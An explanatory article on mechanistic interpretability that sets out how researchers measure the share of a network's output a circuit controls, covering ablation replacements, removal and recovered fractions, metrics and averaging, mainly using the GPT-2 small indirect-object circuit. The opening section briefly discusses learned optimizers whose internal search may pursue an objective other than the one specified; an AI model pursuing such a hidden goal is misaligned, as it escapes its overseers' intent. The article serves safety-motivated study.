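# Measuring how much of a neural network's output one circuit controls

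## Circuits, behaviours and interventions

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that carries out a particular behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. Researchers who find a circuit usually report a percentage, which is roughly the share of the behaviour it accounts for. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies the computations inside a network as well as its outputs. Part of the interest in these percentages comes from AI safety, where researchers want to know how much of a network's output a small part would determine if it pursued a goal while the rest followed simple rules.

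Here, a system "pursues a goal" if it is an optimizer as defined in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019), meaning that it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. Image classifiers generally don't search when they run either, but apply rules tuned by training. Training can also produce a network that does search, and the objective of that search may differ from the one its programmers specified. People who study learned optimisation want to measure how far such a search determines what the network does, because the danger from a misdirected search depends on it. A search that determines nearly every output calls for different precautions from one that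 the surrounding rules usually outweigh. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer", their term for a learned optimizer, for the whole network and warn against applying it to a subsystem, so their definition does not say how to classify a network that combines search with other rules.

In Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose neural network proposes moves, look-ahead seems to share control of the output with other computations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the network represents the best moves of later turns and that, in some positions, its choice of move depends on them. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, then checked which move the network would have chosen if the computation had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the winning move ranked first at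 an intermediate layer but not at the end; the same selection rules gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. The look-ahead worked normally in the puzzles the network failed, but late layers had shifted the choice towards safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's activations against that preference, it solved most of them. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) leaves open whether the look-ahead is planning or elaborate pattern matching. In either case, it is hard to say what percentage of control the look-ahead has in the failed puzzles, because it finds the winning move and measurably affects the output, yet the network plays a different move.

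### How a transformer adds up its output

Most of the evidence on circuits comes from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. A fixed function converts the logits into probabilities, so that if one token's logit exceeds another's by d, the first token is e^d times as probable as the second.

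Between the tokens and the logits, the network holds a vector (a long list of numbers) at each position in the text. The vector starts as an embedding, which encodes the token and its place in the sequence. Each layer then adds to it, first through a set of attention heads and then through a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

An attention head moves information from one position to another. It computes a query at the receiving position, and a key at that position and each earlier one. The match between the query and each key sets that position's weight, and the weights sum to one. The head also computes a value at each of these positions, averages the values using the weights, and adds a transformed version of the average to the vector at the receiving position. Researchers say that a head "attends" to a token when the weight on it is large. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical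 Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the positions a head takes information from are separable from the information it takes. An earlier component can therefore influence a head through its queries, its keys or its values.

An MLP works on one position at a time. It maps the vector at that position into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, maps the result back and adds it to the original vector. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention heads usually route and combine information across positions, while MLPs often transform it or retrieve stored facts.

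Elhage and colleagues gave the name residual stream to the running sum that results. The stream does no processing of its own. Every head and every MLP takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the final vector at a position is

final vector = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs

and a last linear map turns that vector into logits. (Transformers also rescale the vector at several points, a step called layer normalisation, which this formula leaves out.) In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, there are 12 layers with 12 heads each. The sum therefore has 157 terms: one embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLPs.

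The sum has 157 terms, one per component, but these terms don't cleanly divide the credit among the components because they depend on each other. What a head in layer 9 adds depends on everything that layers 0 to 8 have added, and a head in layer 3 may contribute almost nothing directly to the final sum while determining what several later heads write.

### Drawing the network as a graph

Researchers keep track of this dependence by drawing the network as a graph, whose arrows follow from the residual sum. If a component f takes the sum a + b as its input, one arrow runs from a to f and another from b to f (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *All Circuits Lead to Rome*). Each attention head receives arrows from the embedding and from every component in earlier layers. Each MLP receives arrows from the same sources and from the heads in its own layer, and the output receives arrows from the embedding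 and every head and MLP. This gives GPT-2 small 11,611 arrows, or 32,491 if the queries, keys and values of each head count as separate inputs, as they often do in practice.

A circuit is a subset of such a graph's components, or of the arrows between them, that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour. The term goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied image classifiers and used the word for a set of features, such as curve detectors, together with the weights that connect them. Work on language models more often uses whole heads and MLPs as the units, and the definition in Barez and colleagues allows either. Any subset of the graph can be proposed as a circuit, but the claim that it is responsible for a behaviour is empirical and needs to be tested.

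Researchers also choose how to represent the network as a graph. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list studies that use layers, heads, single neurons or learned features as the units. They also describe three ways to draw the same transformer, all of which compute the same function. In the first, components act on a shared stream; in the second, an arrow joins every pair of components that can interact; in the third, every path from input to output appears separately. The drawings differ in what an experimenter can change separately. Changing a component's output in the first drawing alters the input to everything after it, while in the second, an experimenter can change the input to just one later component. The word "component" therefore can't be defined more precisely than "any part of the network that can be changed separately",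 and what counts as a small part depends on the drawing.

The behaviour must also be defined. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a distribution of prompts, a rule that gives the correct answer to each, and a measure of success. This measure, or behaviour metric, is a single number. When a paper reports that a circuit explains part of a behaviour, it has calculated a fraction of this number.

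### Interventions

The standard test of a causal claim about a component is an intervention. The experimenter runs the network on an input, replaces one activation (the vector that a component has just produced) with another value, and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. The experimenter then compares the behaviour metric from this run with the metric from an unmodified run on the same input. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) writes the operation as do(h := h̃), where h is the activation and h̃ is its replacement. The notation comes from causal inference, where "do" distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls this a hard intervention, meaning one that overrides whatever normally produces the variable and fixes the variable at a constant. The constant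 can be any value, but an important special case is the interchange intervention, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats formally and which uses the value that the same variable takes when the network runs on a different input.

Joshi and colleagues give an example that shows what an intervention adds to a correlation. Suppose the activations of one layer accurately predict whether a language model will refuse a request. That layer may be producing the refusals, but it is just as possible that an earlier layer encodes some other concept, which affects both those activations and, by a separate route, the refusals. The prediction would be equally accurate in both cases, so more observations of the same kind would not distinguish them.

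An experimenter can overwrite the layer's activations and leave everything before them unchanged. If the refusal rate then changes, the effect must have passed through those activations, because the experimenter altered nothing else. If the rate doesn't change, a common source of the activations and the refusals becomes the more likely explanation, though not a certain one, since later components sometimes compensate for a change. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) applies the same distinction to models that reason in hidden activations, noting that information a researcher can extract from an activation may not affect what the network does next.

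Interventions often show less than their descriptions suggest. According to Joshi and colleagues, a successful intervention shows that changing a particular activation changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show that the activation is *the* refusal mechanism, and the result does not extend to new kinds of prompt without further argument. Both limits also apply to any percentage based on interventions.

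### The indirect object task

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the circuit that researchers have tested most often, which GPT-2 small uses to identify indirect objects. GPT-2 small is tiny by the standards of 2026, but this circuit is still the usual reference, and Zhang and colleagues measured automated methods against it in September 2026.

The task is indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next token is "Mary", the name of the person who receives the drink. Wang and colleagues generated many such prompts from 15 sentence templates, with random names, places and objects. Their main behaviour metric is the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It is positive when the right name has the higher logit, and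 it does not measure how likely the network is to predict a name at all. The average across 100,000 prompts was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. For comparison, they used prompts with the same grammar but three different names, so there is no right answer. Miller and colleagues give the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for".

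A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out any that appears twice, and answering with the one left. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does something close to this with 26 attention heads in seven classes. Labels such as 9.6 give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
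| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by a second route, through the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
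| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over the copying if the name movers stop working |

The name movers are heads near the end of the network that attend from the last position to a name earlier in the sentence and raise that name's logit. They favour "Mary" only because the S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) write into their queries and so reduce their attention to "John". The S-inhibition heads carry two signals, one about which name repeats and one about where it first occurred, and the position signal has the larger effect.

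Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with their outputs from a version of the prompt in which Mary gives and John receives. The average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the network now favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". But the S-inhibition heads do this largely by redirecting the name movers, which write the answer, so most of the effect could be attributed to either class of head.

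The negative name movers work against the right answer, so a component's contribution can be negative. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the network less confident in its predictions, which would reduce its training loss when it is wrong. The backup name movers contribute little while the ordinary name movers are working. The experimenters found these backup heads only because they had disabled the ordinary name movers and seen that the network could still do the task.

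All 26 members of the circuit are attention heads, because the study left the MLPs intact when looking for the circuit. In preliminary tests, Wang and colleagues disabled the MLPs one at a time, and the network still did the task well unless the disabled MLP was in the first layer. It could not do the task when they disabled all the later MLPs together. Any figure for how much of the output the 26 heads control therefore applies only with the MLPs intact.

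## Two fractions: what is lost without a circuit and what it recovers alone

An experimenter can test how much of a behaviour depends on a circuit by disabling the circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour disappears, or by disabling everything else and measuring how much remains. Both tests use ablation, which overwrites a component's normal activation with a replacement value, such as zero or the activation's average. The choice of value affects the result.

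Let M be the whole network, C the circuit and m the behaviour metric, averaged over a set of prompts. Four measurements turn the tests into percentages:

- m(M), with nothing ablated
- m(C), with everything outside the circuit ablated
- m(M without C), with only the circuit ablated
- m(∅), with every component ablated

The two fractions are

recovered fraction = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

removal fraction = (m(M) − m(M without C)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

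Both fractions have the same denominator, which is how far the components together raise the metric above its floor, m(∅). Papers usually call the recovered fraction "faithfulness", and *MIB* defines it this way. Some papers leave out the floor. Miller and colleagues note that the 87% originally reported for the indirect object circuit is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full network's. If the network scores 4, the circuit scores 2 and the floor is 1, the circuit recovers 50% without subtracting the floor and 33% with it subtracted.

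### How the fractions are related

Let R be everything outside the circuit. Ablating C leaves R running, so m(M without C) is the same measurement as m(R), as long as the replacement values are the same. Therefore

removal fraction of C = (m(M) − m(R)) / (m(M) − m(∅)) = 1 − recovered fraction of R

The removal fraction of a circuit is thus the part of the behaviour that the rest of the network cannot produce alone. Subtracting the circuit's recovered fraction from its removal fraction gives

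(m(M) − m(C) − m(R) + m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The numerator is the interaction between the circuit and the rest, which is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. The two fractions are equal only when this interaction is zero. Interactions between components inside the circuit, however strong, do not cause a gap.

A toy network with two parts, A and B, shows how large the gap can get. Each part is either on or off, and the output follows one of three rules.

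| Rule | Both off | Only A on | Only B on | Both on | A's removal fraction | A's recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6A + 4B | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 if both are on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 if either is on | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% | 100% |

When the output is 6A + 4B, the parts don't interact, and both tests give 60% for A and 40% for B. When the output needs both parts, removing either one loses 100% of it and either one alone recovers none, so the removal fractions add up to 200% and the recovered fractions to zero. When either part is enough, removing one loses nothing and either one alone recovers 100%, so the removal fractions add up to zero and the recovered fractions to 200%. In these last two cases, neither fraction is a part's share of the output. Other rules for dividing credit, such as the Shapley value from game theory, give each part 50%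 in both cases.

Real circuits seem to contain all three patterns. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call them ADDER, AND and OR gates and analyse how they affect circuit searches. The smallest set of connections that preserves the output includes every connection into each AND gate but only one into each OR gate. The smallest set whose removal destroys the output includes every connection into each OR gate but only one into each AND gate. Two perfect searches can therefore return different circuits for the same behaviour. In the language models they studied, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often joined paths for different functions that the behaviour needed.

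### Necessity and sufficiency

Researchers often describe a high removal fraction as evidence that a circuit is necessary and a high recovered fraction as evidence that it is sufficient. In the toy network, A is necessary but not sufficient when the output needs both parts, and sufficient but not necessary when either part alone is enough. Whether A is necessary or sufficient depends on the rest of the network. For example, adding a backup for A would make A unnecessary without changing A.

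Small sets of connections are often far more necessary than sufficient. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating the 20 highest-ranked connections left less than 10% of the behaviour in each of four models, a removal fraction above 90%. The circuits that could produce the behaviour alone were often large and spread out. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) studied steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, in this case to make it refuse or comply with requests. About 10% of the connections recovered 85% of the steering effect, and the remaining connections recovered almost none of it. By the identity above, the circuit's removal fraction was therefore close to 100%. Smaller circuits recovered less, but the connections outside them still recovered almost nothing, so the gap between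 the two fractions was wider.

A high removal fraction is weak evidence that a circuit performs the task, because damage to any of many parts will stop a network from working. *MIB* gives no automatic score for removal in ordinary language models, partly because ablating only some of a circuit can already ruin performance. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, correct for general damage by also ablating a random set of components of the same size and type. Their necessity score is the extra accuracy lost when they ablate the circuit instead of the random set, divided by the full model's accuracy. For most of their six tasks, circuits made of attention heads and MLPs passed this test. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks, depending on how they had found the circuits. The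 circuits shared most of their MLPs, so much of what they measured as necessary for one task was also necessary for the others.

Some papers use "sufficiency" for another test. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Pythia-1b chooses "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Their circuit consists of one attention head and 18 MLP neurons. They measured the log probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one, which equals the logit difference. It averaged 3.48. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages lowered it to 0.76, so they call the circuit 78% necessary. They then replaced the activations with those from the partner sentence, which has a plural subject if the original's is singular and a singular one if it is plural. This lowered the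 difference to −2.29. Replacing the whole input with the partner sentence would have lowered it to −3.48. The circuit therefore accounted for 83% of the full shift from 3.48 to −3.48, and they call it 83% sufficient.

Both the 78% and the 83% are removal fractions as defined here. In both experiments, Yao and colleagues overwrote the circuit and left the rest of the network running, and only the replacement value differed. The similarity of the two numbers is therefore no evidence that the circuit works independently of the rest of the network. The 83% shows that the circuit can switch the verb while the rest is running. Yao and colleagues avoided ablating the rest because it is hard to define, especially for single components.

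### The choice of behaviour metric

The same ablation can give very different fractions depending on the metric. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and on every prompt the logit difference is 4 for the full network, 2 for the circuit alone, and 0 with everything ablated. The probability of the right answer is then 98.2%, 88.1%, and 50%, respectively.

| Metric | Full network | Circuit alone | Everything ablated | Recovered fraction |
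|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.5 | 79% |
| KL divergence from the full network | 0 | 0.073 | 0.603 | 88% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 50% (guessing) | 100% |

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the full network gives each possible token a probability p and the circuit gives it q, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens. It is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) converts the divergence into a recovered fraction, 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence with every connection cut. The fractions in the table are calculated the same way.

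The logit difference compares only two tokens, whereas KL divergence measures every change to the prediction, including changes to words unrelated to the task. Chen, Yang and colleagues report both KL divergence and accuracy because other researchers disagree about which is better. Accuracy measures only whether the right answer ranks first, so it can miss large changes and quickly reaches 0% or 100%. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), accuracy was 0.0% after ablation for 69 of 75 circuits. By that measure all 69 were completely necessary, so accuracy could not show whether some mattered more than others.

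The metric also affects whether parts appear to interact. Suppose the output of the toy rule 6A + 4B is the logit difference between two answers. A's removal and recovered fractions are both 60% when measured in logits. When the metric is the probability of the right answer, they are about 4% and 99.5%, because either part alone already makes that answer almost certain. A and B then look like backups for each other, even though the network's computation hasn't changed. Researchers who claim that two components are redundant, or that their effects add up, therefore need to state the metric they used.

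### Negative fractions and fractions above 100%

Both fractions can be negative or exceed 100%. Suppose A adds 10 to a logit difference and B subtracts 4, so the full network scores 6. A alone scores 10, so its recovered fraction is 167%, and B's is −67%. The removal fractions are the same because the parts don't interact. A's and B's fractions still add up to 100%, but they measure net influence, in which opposing contributions cancel. Gross influence counts the size of each contribution regardless of direction, and by that measure A has 10/14, or 71%, and B has 29%.

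A recovered fraction above 100% means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full network does, often because it leaves out components that oppose the answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. A fraction below zero means the circuit does worse than the network with everything ablated. Khadka's KL score cannot exceed 100%, because any departure from the full network's prediction lowers the score, even one that makes the right answer more likely.

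Zhang and colleagues measured a recovered fraction of 149% for indirect object circuits in GPT-2 small when they replaced activations outside the circuit with averages. The method that found these circuits was trained to match the network's predictions, so even training for a match doesn't guarantee a fraction near 100%.

Opposing contributions can also occur within one component. Yao and colleagues split the output of their attention head into a single direction that carries the subject's number and the remaining 255 dimensions. Ablating only the single direction gave a removal fraction of 71%. Ablating the other dimensions gave −4.5%, so the network did slightly better without them. Ablating the whole head gave 67%, which is the net result of these opposing effects.

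In the extreme case, opposing parts cancel completely. In a LessWrong post about circuit metrics, Niels and Iván describe a toy network in which one part does the task perfectly while two others always output +1 and −1. Removing just one of these two ruins the output, so each has a removal fraction of 100%. Removing both changes nothing, so the pair has a removal fraction of zero. How important the +1 and −1 parts appear therefore depends on whether they are treated as one component or two.

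### Scoring circuits of many sizes

*MIB* uses two separate scores because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different aims: finding the components that help with a task, and finding all the components that affect it, including those that make performance worse. To compute either score, a search method first rates the importance of every connection. The benchmark then builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measures the recovered fraction f of each. With k as the proportion of connections in the circuit C_k, the scores are

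circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫ f(C_k) dk

circuit-model distance (CMD) = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. CPR is the area under the curve of f, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and zero is best. The circuits for CPR take the connections with the highest ratings first, which leaves those that oppose the answer until last. The circuits for CMD take the largest ratings first, whether positive or negative.

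The two scores can show how much cancelling goes on inside a network. In the language model Gemma-2 2B, one search method had a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on the indirect object task. When circuits took the helpful connections first, they recovered 320% of the behaviour on average across sizes. Circuits that also included strong opposing connections stayed close to the full network. The helpful connections therefore have a far larger gross influence than the final logit difference suggests, because the opposing ones cancel most of it.

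Both scores average over circuit sizes to compare search methods, so neither is the share of any particular circuit. They also give large circuits a lot of weight, because half of the range of k lies between 50% and 100% of the connections. The benchmark joins its measurements with straight lines, so a method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole network still gets a CPR of 0.25. Randomly chosen connections get the same score in GPT-2 small.

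*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark, suggests using CPR to find what makes a model perform well and CMD to explain everything it does, including undesirable behaviour. Different teams did best on the two scores. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalise a method for correctly finding opposing components, because including them lowers f and can move f further from 1. The objection is right about small circuits that include an opposing component before the helpful ones it balances. But leaving opposing components out altogether would give a misleading picture of how the network arrives at its output.

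### The order of averaging

Even with one circuit and one metric, the percentage recovered depends on how it is averaged over prompts. Suppose the full network has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, the circuit alone has 2 and 1, and the floor is zero. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 1.5/2.05, or 73%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 1,000%, which average to 525%.

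Dividing the averages weights each prompt's percentage by the network's logit difference on that prompt, so prompts with a difference near zero hardly count. When the percentages are averaged instead, those prompts can outweigh all the others. Miller and colleagues found this problem in the indirect object circuit, where some prompts gave percentages in the tens of thousands. Averaging the percentages gave a substantially higher figure than the original method, which divided the averages.

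Dividing the averages is more stable, but it can hide large differences between prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured a recovered fraction of 95.6% for the original 26-head circuit. The circuit chose the same name as the full network on 99.5% of the prompts the network got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The network is usually right on this task, so a circuit can recover nearly all of the average logit difference without reproducing most of the network's errors.

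## Ablation: removing a component and choosing what replaces it

The removal and recovered fractions both depend on what replaces a component's output, because a transformer has no "off" setting for a component. Later components always receive some vector from an attention head, and any vector, even zero, can change what they compute. Removing a head therefore means comparing the normal network with one in which the head outputs a different vector. For the indirect object circuit, three common replacements give recovered fractions of 64%, 91% and 96%.

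### The replacement values

Suppose a head's activation at the end of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" encodes that a name should come next and that the name should be "Mary". Every prompt in the task calls for a name, but the correct name varies. The usual replacements for the activation differ in how much of this information they delete and what they put in its place.

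| Replacement | What the experimenter writes | Question it asks | What later components still receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | What if the component wrote nothing? | Nothing from the component |
| Noise | The normal value plus random noise | What if the signal were blurred? | A weakened form of the whole signal |
| Mean | The component's average activation over a set of prompts | What if it ignored the differences between those prompts? | A name should come next |
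| Resample | Its activation on another prompt, chosen at random | What if it responded to a different prompt? | A name should come next, and probably a wrong name |
| Matched prompt | Its activation on a version of the same prompt with one thing altered | What if it lacked only the altered information? | Everything the two prompts share |
| Optimal | The constant that best preserves the network's output | How well could the network do without the component's information about this prompt? | A name should come next, plus whatever fixed signal helps most |

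Many papers, including those of Miller and of Zhang and their colleagues, use "resample" for matched prompts as well.

Zero ablation deletes the component's term from the residual sum, including the part that is the same on every prompt. Zeroing everything outside a circuit therefore also removes the contributions that oppose the answer, which can raise a small circuit's score. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and treated single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads as components. Eight of them were enough to produce the model's prediction at a position when Oskin zeroed all the others there. In the same model, the contributions against the predicted token totalled about twenty times the net contribution in its favour.

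Noise leaves some of the original signal in place. Researchers usually add it to the input, for example to the words "The Eiffel Tower" in a prompt that asks which city the tower is in. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) compared this with replacing the same words with a learned constant. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6% on normal prompts, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. They then restored the normal output of five neighbouring attention layers at a time. This recovered at most 42.6% of the right answer's probability with the constant and 20.2% with noise.

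The information a mean keeps depends on the prompts used to compute it. A mean over indirect object prompts keeps the information that a name comes next, while a mean over ordinary web text would remove most of that information. Researchers usually compute a separate mean for each position in the prompt. If only the longest prompt reaches the last position, the mean there is just that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson pooled the later positions to avoid this.

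Resampling removes a component's information about the current prompt and also inserts information about another prompt. Li and Janson illustrate the effect of the inserted information with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information were missing, the classifier could do no better than give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead carries its activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 100%, and the loss is infinite.

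Miller and colleagues found the same effect in Pythia-2.8B, a language model that can recall whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When they replaced all its activations with means, the model was right about 33% of the time, which is what guessing among the three sports would give. When they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was right 0% of the time. The floor m(∅) therefore has to be measured with the same kind of ablation as the other measurements. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), the floor of one accuracy score was 0 with activations from other inputs and about 0.5 with zeros. Several gradient-based search methods that did well with activations from other inputs also did much worse with zeros.

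### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson argue that a component's importance should measure only what the network loses without that component's information about the current input. They call a replacement "total" if it does not depend on that input. Zeros, means, random resampling and optimal constants meet this condition, but noise and matched prompts do not, since both can retain information about the input.

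Let M(X) be the network's output on input X, and let M_A(X, a) be its output when an experimenter sets component A to the value a. With L as a measure of the distance between two outputs, such as KL divergence, the optimal constant is

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M_A(X, a), M(X)) over the task's inputs

The average loss at a\* is the component's importance. There is no formula for a\*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. The mean would already be optimal if L were squared distance and the output depended linearly on the component, but in most networks the dependence is far from linear.

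No total ablation can give a lower expected loss than a\*. If the experimenter draws the replacement at random, independently of the input, the expected loss is an average of the losses from the possible constants, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Zero and the mean are also constants, so a\* does at least as well as either.

The choice of replacement matters because a replacement not only deletes information but can also give later components false information. It can match what a different input would produce, or contradict the information other components carry. Li and Janson call this false information "spoofing". Neither a vector of zeros nor the constant that minimizes loss contains information about the input, so if zeros cause a greater loss, the extra loss must come from spoofing.

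On the indirect object task, most of the measured loss seems to come from the replacement values rather than from the component's removal. Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zeros, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 33.0% of the loss under means. By this measure, nearly nine tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation comes from the zeros. The choice of replacement also changes how components rank. The ranking under optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking under matched prompts and 0.590 with the ranking under zeros.

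The same holds for whole circuits. Among circuits with 1,000 connections, the best one under optimal ablation had a loss 88% lower than the best under resampling, 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 32% lower than the best under matched prompts. Small circuits can therefore reproduce more of the behaviour than earlier tests suggested, if well-chosen constants replace the outputs of the rest of the network.

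Those constants are also the method's main weakness. Li and Janson acknowledge that the constants may activate mechanisms the network does not normally use for the task. They think this unlikely for complex tasks, because dormant mechanisms would waste capacity, but the backup name movers in GPT-2 small are close to being such a mechanism. Optimal ablation also measures the least damage that losing a component's information could do, so a component that normally determines the output can get a low score if a constant would work almost as well.

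### Redwood Research's objections to zero and mean ablation

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, prefers resampling. The appendix to its *Causal scrubbing* (2022) gives three objections to using zeros or means to show that a component does not matter.

One objection is that zeros and means take the network outside its normal range of operation. A component's activations may lie on a curve or in several clusters, and both zero and the average may be far from them. Zeros are less unusual for a network trained with dropout, which switches off random parts during training, but most language models under study were not trained this way. The objection is correct, but it also applies to resampling. Li and Janson point out that one neuron's value is usually predictable from the others in its layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination that never occurs in normal use. A resampled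 activation is normal by itself but may be inconsistent with the activations around it. On the indirect object task, resampling caused an average loss of 0.056 per component, almost the same as zeros (0.058) and more than means (0.041). Some of the loss from resampling comes from inserting wrong names, so the comparison doesn't show which replacement is the most abnormal, but it provides no evidence that resampling disturbs the network less.

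Redwood also objects that a fixed replacement can shift the score in either direction for reasons unrelated to the task. Suppose a model estimates a quantity whose true value is 10, and its answers are 1 higher when an irrelevant component is set to its mean. If the model would have guessed 12, ablation raises the error from 2 to 3, and the component looks useful. If it would have guessed 8, the error falls from 2 to 1, and the component looks harmful. Random resampling avoids this bias because an irrelevant component keeps its usual spread of values. This advantage disappears when experimenters choose the replacement prompts systematically. In the sports task, every replacement came from an athlete in a different sport, so the shift always went against the right answer.

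The remaining objection is that zeros and means remove variation the network may rely on. Redwood describes a network with modules M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout. It normally uses M1 and M2, but if M2 outputs zero, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. Zeroing M2 therefore makes M2 look irrelevant, but resampling it hurts performance because the network still uses M2's output, which is now wrong. Redwood calls the example somewhat unrealistic, though the backup name movers behave much like M3.

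This is a good argument against inferring from a harmless ablation that the network wasn't using the component, but it does not make resampling the better measure of how much the component contributes. The network in the example can do without M2, and zero ablation correctly shows this. Resampling shows that the network uses M2's output, but the size of the drop also depends on how misleading the inserted values are. Resampling also cannot detect a signal that is the same on every prompt.

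### Signals that hardly change

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found a signal of this kind in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Yavuz gave the model ten questions about capital cities, each with two options labelled A and B, and measured the margin, which is the logit of the right letter minus the logit of the wrong one. Yavuz picked 12 MLP neurons that had large effects when zeroed, then replaced all 12 at once.

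Zeroing the chosen neurons lowered the margin by 27%, and by 24% on ten new questions. Zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect, and the chosen neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect. By the usual standards, these results are good evidence that the group matters. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, or with the average of those values, the margin changed by 1% or less.

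The activations were nearly constant across questions. Their median size was 2.53, and a typical neuron differed from its average on the other questions by only 0.12. Replacing an activation with its value from another question therefore barely changed it, while replacing it with zero changed it a lot. Choosing neurons by the effect of zeroing them also makes such a result more likely, because it favours neurons with large activations whether or not these vary. In Yavuz's second study, on two-step questions, however, neurons chosen for zeroing were about as sensitive to values from other questions as to zeros.

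A constant signal cannot tell the network that the answer is Paris, but it can still affect how strongly the network prefers the right answer. It probably does not do this by adding a fixed amount to one letter's score, because that would raise the margin when the letter is right and lower it when the letter is wrong. The same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the options. A more likely explanation is that the signal amplifies a difference that other components compute, as in

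margin = (0.73 + 0.27c) × e

where e is the evidence for the right letter and c is a signal that equals 1 on every question. Setting c to zero removes 27% of the margin. Resampling c changes nothing, and neither does replacing it with its mean. So 27% of the margin depends on the neurons being active, but the neurons do not help to determine which answer the network prefers.

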